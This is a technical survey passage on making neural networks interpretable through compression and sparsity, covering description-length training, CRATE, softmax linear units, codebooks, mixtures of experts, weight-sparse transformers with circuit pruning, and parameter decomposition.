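A bottleneck limits one layer, but the encoder and decoder around it can be as large as the researcher likes. Description length can cover the whole network. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimise

|G| + |D:G|,

where |G| is the number of bits needed to write down the network and |D:G| is the number needed to transmit the training data with the network's predictions. The second term is the usual prediction loss. The first covers the number of units, the function each unit computes, the connections and the weights.

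Each weight is a fraction. Its code has one bit for the sign, followed by codes for the numerator and denominator that get longer as those numbers grow. In this scheme, 2/5 takes 12 bits. A unit's activation function also adds to the total, from 0 bits for a linear unit to 8 for one that switches abruptly between 0 and 1.

The number of bits changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead:

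1. Create 125,000 random networks, divided into 250 separate populations.
2. Pick two networks from a population and compare their total description lengths.
3. Replace the longer one with a mutated copy of the shorter. A mutation can add or remove a unit or connection, or change a weight or a unit's function.
4. Repeat for up to 25,000 generations, occasionally moving networks between populations.

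The tasks were mostly formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. The language aⁿbⁿ, for example, contains every string with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A *recurrent* network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries values forward, can solve it by counting. After training on 500 strings, the evolved network reached the lowest possible loss, 0.258 bits per character, while the best of 84 conventional configurations reached 0.510.

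The evolved networks were also small enough that, for six of the eight tasks, Lan and colleagues could prove how the network behaves on inputs of any length, which testing alone cannot establish. But the method sometimes failed. With only 100 training strings for aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ, the evolved network got 68.6 per cent of the predictable steps right, compared with 99.8 per cent for a conventional network.

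### How a weight penalty leaves an exact solution

Most training penalises the size of the weights instead, using their absolute values (L1) or their squares (L2). Either penalty shrinks a nonzero weight away from its correct value. L1 does this just as it shrinks the coefficients of a sparse dictionary. For L2, if moving a weight from its correct value w* to w raises the error by ½c(w − w*)², a penalty of λw² makes the best weight w* × c/(c + 2λ).

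Exact rules can be sensitive to small changes in a network's weights. For example, a network for aⁿbⁿ can add 1 to a counter for each a, subtract 1 for each b, and predict the end of the string when the counter falls below 0.5. If training shrinks only the first weight, to 0.99, the counter stands at 0.49 after 51 a's and 50 b's, and the network ends the string one b too early. The training data may not include strings long enough to expose this mistake. If each string has a 30 per cent chance of stopping at each further value of n, fewer than 1 in 1,000 have n above 20.

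The penalties also measure simplicity differently. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. An L1 penalty favours 0.02234 because it is smaller. The coding formula above favours 0.1, which takes 12 bits as 1/10, while 0.02234 takes 57 bits as 1117/50,000. A small weight can therefore hold a lot of memorised information in its digits. Having few weights does not prevent this, since a single weight could in principle encode a whole training set.

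Abudy and colleagues tested the penalties by starting the genetic search from networks that already solved each task exactly. The table shows the selected network's size in bits and how far its test loss was above the theoretical optimum.

| Task | Starting size | Description length | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 (0.0%) | 366 (0.1%) | 602 (3.2%) |
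| One kind of bracket | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) |
| Two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) |
| Simple English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) |

Test losses compare the three methods more fairly than bit counts, because only one method was designed to reduce the number of bits. On all six tasks, the L1 and L2 networks fitted the training data better than the exact network. They had learned accidental patterns in the sample, which added little to their penalties because the weights involved were small.

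Minimising description length can also select an inexact network. For two kinds of bracket, the search shortened the description of the network by 252 bits and lengthened that of the training data by about 9 bits, so the total fell even though the test loss rose. If the extra bits for the data grew in proportion to the sample size, the exact network would have the shorter total only with about 29 times as much data.

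The result does not depend entirely on the genetic search. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) had shown for one formal language that the correct solution is an optimum under description length but not with L1, L2, dropout or early stopping. Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent from exact networks on three tasks. On the task with one kind of bracket, the excess test loss rose from 0.8 to 5.0 per cent with L1 and 4.4 per cent with L2, but only to 1.0 per cent with no penalty. They used only λ = 1 on this task, so a weaker penalty might have done less harm. Nobody has shown that the genetic search works for large language models, and Abudy and colleagues name the lack of a gradient as its main limitation.

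### Rate reduction

Ma, Tsao and Shum (2022), in *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence*, reject the shortest possible description as a goal, because it is too hard to compute and its codes have no useful structure. Their *principle of parsimony* asks for representations that are both compact and well organised. They measure this with a *coding rate*, the approximate number of bits needed to specify one representation to a given precision. If the representations are the columns of a matrix Z and follow a Gaussian distribution, the rate is

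R(Z) = ½ log det(I + αZZᵀ),

where α depends on the precision, the dimension and the number of representations. The *rate reduction* is the rate for all the data together minus the average rate within each class.

Suppose two equally common classes lie in a plane, every representation is at a distance of 1 from the origin, and the precision is 0.1. If the classes lie along perpendicular axes, the rate is 6.66 bits for all the data and 3.83 bits within each class, so the rate reduction is 2.83 bits. If both classes lie along the same axis, both rates are 3.83 bits and the reduction is zero.

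Maximising this difference compresses each class but spreads the classes apart, so it increases the number of bits needed for the data as a whole. It also does not depend on the choice of axes, because rotating all the representations leaves both rates unchanged. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, therefore added a sparsity term. They replaced the classes with K learned subspaces, with bases U, and set out to maximise

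R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀,

where Rᶜ is the sum of the rates within the subspaces and the last term counts the nonzero entries of Z.

They used this objective to design CRATE, a version of the transformer. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, alternate attention layers, which move information between tokens, with layers that process each token separately. In CRATE, the attention step is meant to lower Rᶜ and the next step to make the result sparse, so each layer performs one approximate step of the optimisation. ReduNet, an earlier design in the same programme, computed its layers directly from the data without ordinary training, but according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) it could need thousands of layers.

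CRATE instead learns its subspaces and dictionaries by ordinary training on a task such as classifying images. Training does not minimise the objective that shaped the architecture. Yu and colleagues nevertheless reported that CRATE's layers compressed and sparsified images, and that its accuracy was close to that of a standard vision transformer. A longer paper, also titled *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), measured each layer and found that representations became sparser with depth, except at the last layer.

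Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found an error in the derivation of the attention step. Rᶜ is a sum of terms ½ log s, where each s is at least 1 and grows with the spread of the data in one direction. Near s = 1,

log s ≈ (s − 1) − ½(s − 1)².

CRATE's attention formula keeps only the gradient of the second term. Lowering that term alone increases s, whereas lowering log s decreases it. In a test with 12 attention layers and no sparsity steps, Rᶜ rose at every layer, although the design was meant to lower it.

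With both steps in place, Hu and colleagues trained CRATE and three variants on small images and measured λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ − R, which should fall from layer to layer. Before training, it fell over roughly the first nine of 12 layers and then rose. Training raised its value at nearly every layer. This is compatible with the longer CRATE paper's finding that a trained network can become sparser from one layer to the next, because sparsity is only one part of the objective.

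Correcting the sign of the attention step raised accuracy on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 from 76.9 to 81.5 per cent. But the usual CRATE, which replaces one of the derived matrices with a freely learned one, reached 86.7 per cent. Adding the objective to the training loss raised its accuracy only to 86.8 per cent. Among 64 trained networks, those with lower values of the objective tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss. So the objective may be a useful guide to generalisation, even though training for accuracy does not lower it.

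### Sparse activations in language models

Other designs keep most of a language model unchanged and restrict its activations. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual activation function with one that makes neurons in the same layer compete. Each neuron's value is multiplied by its share of a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1:

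output = x × softmax(x).

With four neurons, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a strong activation in one neuron keeps 95 per cent of its size. The input (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so two weaker activations each keep only 37 per cent. The function therefore discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons.

This change alone made the models worse at predicting text. Elhage and colleagues restored performance by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation. In blind ratings, the share of neurons with an apparent meaning rose from about 35 to 60 per cent.

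The normalisation also let the network get around the constraint. It turns (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1), and an original input of (4, 4, 0, 0) gives the same result. Small, spread-out activations can therefore regain their full strength before they reach the next layer. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the design may make some features easier to read while hiding others in superposition. The share of readable neurons is therefore poor evidence that the network has fewer concepts.

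*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) replaces a layer's activation with the sum of the k vectors most similar to it in a learned list, the *codebook*. Each of these vectors, called a code, is either present or absent, so it cannot hold extra information in its strength. Choosing codes has no useful gradient, so training passes the gradient through that step as if the activation had not changed. Later layers receive only the chosen codes, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually leaves the network running on its original activations.

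The language models built to use few internal variables had up to 410 million parameters and lost only a modest amount of performance. In a simpler task, a network had to track which state a system was in, and there were far more possible states than neurons. The network assigned different codes to different states, and switching a code on made it behave as if the system were in the corresponding state.

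A codebook limits how many codes are active at once and how many there are in total, but the researcher chooses both limits. These choices affect whether codes stand for attributes or for combinations of attributes, as they do in an ordinary dictionary. They matter more in a codebook because the network has to compute with the codes it learns.

### Mixtures of experts

The most widely used sparse design is the *mixture of experts*, which was not made for interpretability. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The sparsity is the ratio of active experts to all experts. Using only a few experts limits the computation per token while allowing the number of features the model can represent to grow.

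In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) studied how dividing a network into experts affects superposition. Their toy models had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. An ordinary (dense) network used all 20 dimensions together, while the others divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts stored fewer features per dimension, and so had less superposition.

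The dense network still reconstructed the features better at every feature sparsity tested, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. It represented more features than it had dimensions, while the expert networks tended to stop at about one feature per dimension. Part of the reduction in superposition therefore came from representing fewer features. In a larger set of models with ordinary starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts did not represent even one feature without superposition.

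Chaudhari and colleagues also describe how enough experts could remove superposition altogether, by giving every possible set of active features its own expert. With 20 features and at most two active at once, that takes 190 experts. This works like the combination dictionary, with experts in place of latents, and avoids overlap by greatly increasing the number of parts.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 real language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a kind of computer code, they trained classifiers on the 1 to 64 most relevant neurons in one expert or one dense layer. If a single neuron works nearly as well as 64, the concept probably has a neuron of its own. Single neurons in experts did much better than single neurons in dense layers. The advantage was greater in models that activate about 6 per cent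 of their experts than in Mixtral, which activates 25 per cent.

Total size does not seem to explain the result. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion.

The test favours experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues picked the best layer for each dense model but the best expert in any layer for each mixture, which gives many more chances of finding a good neuron in the mixtures. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router may already have largely sorted the tokens by concept. If 90 per cent of the tokens reaching an expert contain the concept, a classifier that always predicts the concept has an F1 score of 0.95. The link with routing sparsity agrees with the toy models, but some of the measured advantage may come from the router rather than from cleaner neurons.

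Herbst and colleagues also treated whole experts as the units to interpret. They used a language model to describe hundreds of experts, many of which appeared to perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting system LaTeX. There are far fewer experts than neurons to label, but each label has to cover the work of every neuron in the expert.

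## Training networks with very few nonzero weights

Nearly all the weights inside each expert of a mixture are nonzero, so a single neuron can still have thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed most of the connections, training small language models with as few as 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the team calls this a bet that a network with many more neurons, each with a few dozen connections, will be easier to understand than an ordinary *dense* network, where nearly every weight is nonzero.

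The bet concerns weight L0, the number of nonzero weights. A post from the same team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, distinguishes this from activation sparsity, where each feature is rarely active, and circuit sparsity, where each feature connects to few others. If the neurons are the features, a low weight L0 guarantees sparse connections between them but doesn't limit the number of neurons.

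### A limit on connections

The layers of a transformer communicate through a vector for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the entries of this vector, or *channels*, and adds its results back to them. To limit how many channels a neuron can read from or write to, Gao and colleagues changed ordinary training as follows:

1. *Update.* AdamW, a standard optimiser, adjusts all the weights, including those at zero.
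2. *Cut.* The program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the others to zero. Every matrix keeps the same share.
3. *Tighten.* That share starts at 100 per cent and falls steadily to its target over the first half of training, or the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models.

Suppose that four weights are 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the two largest in magnitude may stay. Setting the others to zero leaves 0.9, −0.6, 0 and 0. If the next update changes these to 0.8, −0.4, 0.5 and 0 (a much larger change than in practice), the third weight replaces the second, so connections can return after a cut. This method sets the number of nonzero weights directly, as TopK does for active latents. A smooth approximation to weight L0 gave slightly worse predictions at every sparsity the team tried.

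Activations are also mildly sparse. At several points in each layer, the model keeps only the quarter of the values with the largest magnitudes. Some activation sparsity made circuits simpler for a given level of performance, but too much made them more complex. The model also has a dense table of 2,048 × 2,048 entries that predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs of tokens.

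### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. In one, the model has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to choose between ".add" and "+=" depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit* that could do the job. A circuit consists of nodes and the edges between them. A node is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. The search, or *pruning*, works like this:

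1. Give every node a switch, which applies to all tokens and all prompts.
2. Fix the activation of each switched-off node at its average over the training text.
3. Train the switches to reduce the error on the task plus a charge for every node left on. The switches jump between on and off, so training uses an approximate gradient.
4. Adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15.

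At a loss of 0.15, the circuit gives the right completion a probability of about 86 per cent on (geometric) average. At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in a sparse model had roughly a sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model. The pruning procedure tests whether a circuit is sufficient, because it freezes every other node. To test whether the circuits were also necessary, Gao and colleagues froze only each circuit's nodes, and performance on the tasks collapsed.

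Counting edges favours sparse models, since any group of nodes has fewer edges when most weights are zero. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from a trained image classifier, retrained it to recover accuracy, and found the circuits behind 100 of its classes. Compared with the dense model's circuits, these had about 3 times fewer weights after 70 per cent pruning and 9 times fewer after 90 per cent, but slightly more nodes. The dense circuits used 15.0 per cent of all nodes, and the pruned ones used 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more. Further training without pruning also enlarged the circuits, but by less.

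A replication on language models suggests that OpenAI's result doesn't come only from counting edges. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer models on simple stories and measured circuit size by counting nodes rather than edges. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. At least two differences between Zhang's and Drori's studies could explain their different results. Zhang cut weights after training, whereas Drori trained with the limit on nonzero weights in place. Zhang's pruned models also had the same nodes as the dense one, whereas Drori's sparse models were 8 to 32 times as wide as the dense one.

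### The quote-closing circuit

The clearest circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 edges to close a quotation mark. It relies on an attention head, which compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each token up to that point. The head averages those tokens' *values*, giving the most weight to tokens whose keys match the query.

The tokens in this task are an opening bracket followed by a double or single quotation mark. One residual channel initially represents double quotes and another represents single quotes. The circuit then works in two steps:

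1. In the first layer, two neurons recombine these channels. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as the key and the second's as the value. The last token therefore attends to the opening quote and receives its type, which determines the prediction.

As an example of the second step, suppose the opening quote has an attention score of 5 and each of 20 other tokens has a score of 0. The quote then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or 88 per cent, of the attention. A value of +1 for a double quote or −1 for a single one reaches the last token as about +0.88 or −0.88, and the sign is enough to choose the right mark.

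The circuit contains a general "quote" variable and another for the type of quote, both active on the same token. An L1 penalty on activations tends to merge such pairs, but weight L0 counts only connections, so it doesn't increase when a second neuron is active or when more inputs use the same connections.

The four main parts (the two neurons, one channel for queries and keys, and one for values) have only 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope researchers could find such a circuit by following its connections, without choosing a task first. One of its nodes also has the same meaning across the whole training text. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But they chose that example by hand, and other nodes are less consistent.

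### Counting brackets and tracking variables

In the bracket-counting task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. Three residual channels detect opening brackets. An attention head averages their combined signal over all preceding tokens and writes the result to a channel that represents nesting depth. A second head converts this depth into a decision by activating strongly only when the depth exceeds a threshold.

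Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the nested list would be classified as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also made it add an extra bracket to a flat list by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. Because the full model failed in these ways, the failures are stronger evidence for the circuit than its own score. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

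For the variable-tracking task, the circuit follows a variable named "current". When the code assigns a set or a string to the variable, one attention head copies the name "current" onto the token for that set or string. When the name appears again later, another head uses it to find the labelled token and copy its type to the position where the model chooses a completion.

The three circuits are not equally easy to separate from the rest of the model:

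| Task | Main parts | Edges connected to those parts | Edges per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a quote | 4 | 41 | about 10 |
| Tracking a variable | 7 | 100 | about 14 |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 | about 47 |

The bracket-counting figure doesn't include the 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges, that the simplified explanation omits. Gao and colleagues think this circuit, and possibly the variable-tracking one, would be hard to trace without data from the task. They spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits. They chose all three for their apparent simplicity, so more typical circuits are probably harder to explain.

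### Fewer connections, more units

At a fixed model size, reducing the number of nonzero weights (weight L0) makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping weight L0 fixed improved both, because the same number of weights can be arranged in more ways. In a layer with four inputs and four outputs, for example, four nonzero weights can go in any of 16 positions, giving 1,820 possible patterns. With eight inputs and eight outputs, they can go in any of 64 positions, giving 635,376 patterns. Training can therefore produce many more networks, including all the narrower ones. Each output also has half as many connections on average, so there are fewer to explain for a given neuron.

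But there are twice as many neurons to name, and the network takes more bits to describe, because specifying which positions are nonzero takes 19.3 bits instead of 10.8. This part of the description grows roughly as weight L0 times the logarithm of the total number of weights. Widening therefore makes individual circuits simpler but the full description longer. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remaining polysemantic nodes might disappear if sparse models grew from thousands of channels to millions, the number of latents in large sparse autoencoders. An auditor inspecting the whole model would then have as many units to examine as with those autoencoders.

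Other measures of simplicity can also conflict with circuit size. Gao and colleagues tested whether each node in a circuit could work as an on–off switch by allowing it only two values. If it can, an explanation needs to cover only when the node is on, not how strongly. The results were noisy, but circuits generally tolerated this restriction better in wider models with the same weight L0. Among models of the same size, circuits tolerated it better when weight L0 was higher, even though lower weight L0 makes circuits smaller. Some nodes are understandable without being binary, such as one with separate values for "outside a list", "in a list" and "in a nested list".

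### Whether a pruned circuit belongs to the model

Small circuits are useful only if they match what the full model does. Drori tested this with sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach, he". About 10 nodes were enough to predict the right pronoun. Drori then replaced the pronouns with nonsense answers, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of only about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate, even though the model had never learned that task.

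In another task, the model had to continue prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", which refers to Leo. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could follow either of two rules: use the gender of the first name, or use the opposite of the gender of the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81 per cent of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found circuits that followed the second rule and gave the right answer almost no probability on these same-gender prompts.

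Some nodes also changed meaning. One node responded to male names in the full model but, with the opposite sign, to female names in the pruned one. Normalisation explains part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the activations, and the final normalisation then magnifies whatever is left, so a minor contribution can look decisive. When Drori fixed the normalisation at the full model's values, circuits became much larger. This improved generalisation in one model but worsened it in another.

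Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is at fault and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori's tests also differ from OpenAI's in an important way, since they set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their averages. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful but larger ones, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues accept that using averages is an imperfect test too. In a stricter test, replacing a node that doesn't matter with any value it takes on other text should make no difference, and their circuits do not fully pass. Correct predictions about the full model's mistakes partly make up for this in the bracket circuit, but most of the 20 circuits have no such support.

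### Testing individual weights

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested weights one at a time across general text. They looked for a short description of *when* each weight matters:

1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change at each position in the text.
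2. Show a language model the passages that account for 90 per cent of the change, and ask for 100 short Python rules that identify such positions.
3. For each rule, restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. Measure how much of the damage each version repairs.
4. Keep the best rule and test it on new text.

Suppose that removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only at the positions where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.0001 above normal, that undoes 90 per cent of the increase. If restoring it only at the other positions leaves the loss 0.0008 above normal, that undoes 20 per cent. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8, and a weight passes if it scores at least 0.75. The rule may apply to at most half of all positions, because a rule that applied everywhere would otherwise get a perfect score. A rule that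 picked half the positions at random would score about 0.5.

The researchers applied the test to samples of nonzero weights from the layers that process each token separately. Two of the models, one sparse and one dense, were Drori's and had the same architecture and training text. The last column counts only weights whose scores were reliably high across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Passed on original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
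|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two Drori models give the best comparison, because OpenAI's model and Pythia differ from each other in much more than sparsity. The sparse model's rate was less than twice the dense model's on the original text, but about six times as high after the repeated tests. Using four different language models to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the models. Weights with larger effects on predictions were easier to describe, and about a quarter of those in the sparse models passed reliably.

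About 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model still have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim claim that the great majority of the parameters have explanations, but they count the weights that are exactly zero, which need no explanation. Some failures may occur because most of the rules use only one token or its neighbours. For one weight in the quote-closing circuit, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

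Describing a neuron's individual weights can be more precise than describing the neuron as a whole, but it takes several descriptions instead of one. In OpenAI's model, for example, one neuron responds to numbers, while its nine input weights have separate rules, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### Cost, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this difference comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits built for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also has to compute gradients for the zero weights,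 because any of them might become nonzero again. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

The team has also not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a challenge. In a forum announcement of the paper, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team aims for one fully interpretable model, perhaps as capable as GPT-3 from 2020, rather than the most advanced systems.

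A sparse model could also help explain a dense one that already exists. Gao and colleagues train the two together with *bridges*, which translate activations between them before each attention layer and each layer of neurons. A bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's channels. Training requires each translation to be accurate and the combined network to predict well when computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

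The researchers tested the bridges with two edits to a four-layer dense model. They changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel from double to single, used a bridge to translate that change, and added it to the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to close with a single quote. Editing a channel that detects lines starting with "if", "while" or "except" made a colon more likely at the end of a line, though the effect was weaker. These results show that some directions carry over between the models, but the dense model may compute them differently.

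*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports an experiment that made GPT-2's attention sparse through further training. Only about 40 to 50 per cent of the sparse model's attention connections matched the strongest ones in the original. This overlap is greater than chance, but low enough to suggest that training for sparsity partly reorganises the computation instead of just removing what was unnecessary. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid training a sparse model by approximating each weight matrix of an existing model as the product of two sparse matrices.

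### Whether sparsity is the right guess

Any attempt to train a network to be interpretable faces a broader objection. A network that predicts the world well has to reflect the world's own structure, and researchers who impose sparsity are guessing what that structure looks like. If they guess wrong, a weak constraint leaves the network as tangled as before, and a strong one makes it perform badly. They learn little from either result about what to try next. Similarly, a small decision tree is easy to read, but a random forest, which combines many trees, can be almost as hard to interpret as a neural network when it is large enough to perform well.

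Supporters of sparse training reply that a rough guess can still be useful. Sparse autoencoders, despite their faults, assume only that few features are active at once, and their latents are often easier to understand than neurons. Weight-sparse training adds the assumption that features have few connections, and circuits become even simpler. On this view, researchers can approach the right structure by adding one constraint at a time and checking whether the network gets easier to understand.

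A constraint that matches the structure of the problem should do little harm to performance, and could even improve it by ruling out bad solutions. Sparse training takes a huge amount of computation, but so much of this is due to hardware that it is hard to tell whether it is evidence against sparsity. Wider models with the same weight L0 make better predictions, but they would probably do so even if the problem had no sparse structure, because a wider model can do everything a narrower one can.

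The circuits offer more direct evidence. One earlier token determines how to close a quotation, so the task has a sparse solution, and its circuit is small and well isolated. Nesting depth depends on brackets anywhere in the text, and its circuit has many more connections to the rest of the model. This difference fits the objection that sparsity helps only where the problem is sparse, though three hand-picked tasks can't establish the pattern.

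The bracket circuit also weakens the claim that researchers learn little from an imperfect guess, since studying it led them to specific mistakes that dense models make too. Deciding what to try next is harder because the available measures disagree. Lowering the weight L0 gives smaller circuits, but their nodes work less well as simple switches. Gao and colleagues accept that weight sparsity may need to be combined with other constraints, such as using only some experts for each input. They also allow that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case no choice of constraint would be enough.

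## Splitting a network's weights into few necessary parts

Weight-sparse training produces a new network, which may compute its answers differently from the dense networks people use. *Parameter decomposition* instead starts from an existing network and splits its weights into parts that add up to the originals. Its stated goals include minimality, which here means the network should need as few parts as possible for any one input.

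Parameter decomposition describes the weights that carry out a network's computation, whereas sparse dictionaries describe the activations that result from it. Every combination of the parts is a possible setting of the network's weights, so the description cannot contain operations that the network's architecture lacks. A transcoder can contain such operations because it replaces a layer with a wider one of a different design.

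### Three versions of the method

Braun et al. proposed *attribution-based parameter decomposition* in January 2025. According to Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, it had three goals:

- *Faithfulness.* The parts add up to the original weights.
- *Minimality.* The network uses as few parts as possible on each input.
- *Simplicity.* Each part involves as few matrices, and as few dimensions within them, as possible.

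For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each part affected the output. It kept the k parts with the highest estimates and trained their sum to reproduce the original output. Each part was as large as the whole network, so 1,000 parts took as much memory as 1,000 networks. The method also worked only for a narrow range of settings, including k. In addition, gradients are often a poor guide to which parts are necessary.

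The stochastic version of June 2025 addressed these problems by using much smaller parts. It learns how many parts each input needs and tests whether a part is necessary by removing random amounts of it. This version recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two on which the earlier method struggled. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then added removals chosen by an adversary and applied the method to a small but complete language model. They call the result *adversarial parameter decomposition*, or VPD.

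### Subcomponents and causal importance

VPD splits each weight matrix into *subcomponents* of the form uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. A subcomponent measures how strongly the incoming activation points along v and writes that amount of u to the output. For example, if v is the "red" direction and the activation contains 0.8 of it, the subcomponent writes 0.8u. Each subcomponent has *rank one* because its output is always a multiple of u.

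A subcomponent of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to specify, instead of about 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so VPD can separate mechanisms that act on features in superposition.

The *causal importance* g of a subcomponent is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether the network needs it at a given token. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. If g is 0, removing all or part of it should leave the output unchanged. Testing every possible removal would take far too many runs, so training works with samples:

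1. A second network predicts g for every subcomponent at every token.
2. The program picks a number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by g + (1 − g)r. With g = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.65. With g = 1, it is always 1.
3. The original network runs with these altered weights, and the program compares the output with the original output.
4. Gradient descent adjusts both the subcomponents and the second network.

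In VPD, the second network is a transformer that takes as input the original model's activations at every token of a passage, including later ones. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model whose weights it helps to describe. The rule for selecting the necessary parts is therefore complex, even if it selects only a few for each token.

### The five losses

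| Loss | What it penalises | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in the output when r is random | 0.5 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the output when an optimiser picks r to do the most damage | 0.5 |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Using the same subcomponent on many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | Squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

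The coefficients differ so much because the losses have different scales. Both reconstruction losses use the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities.

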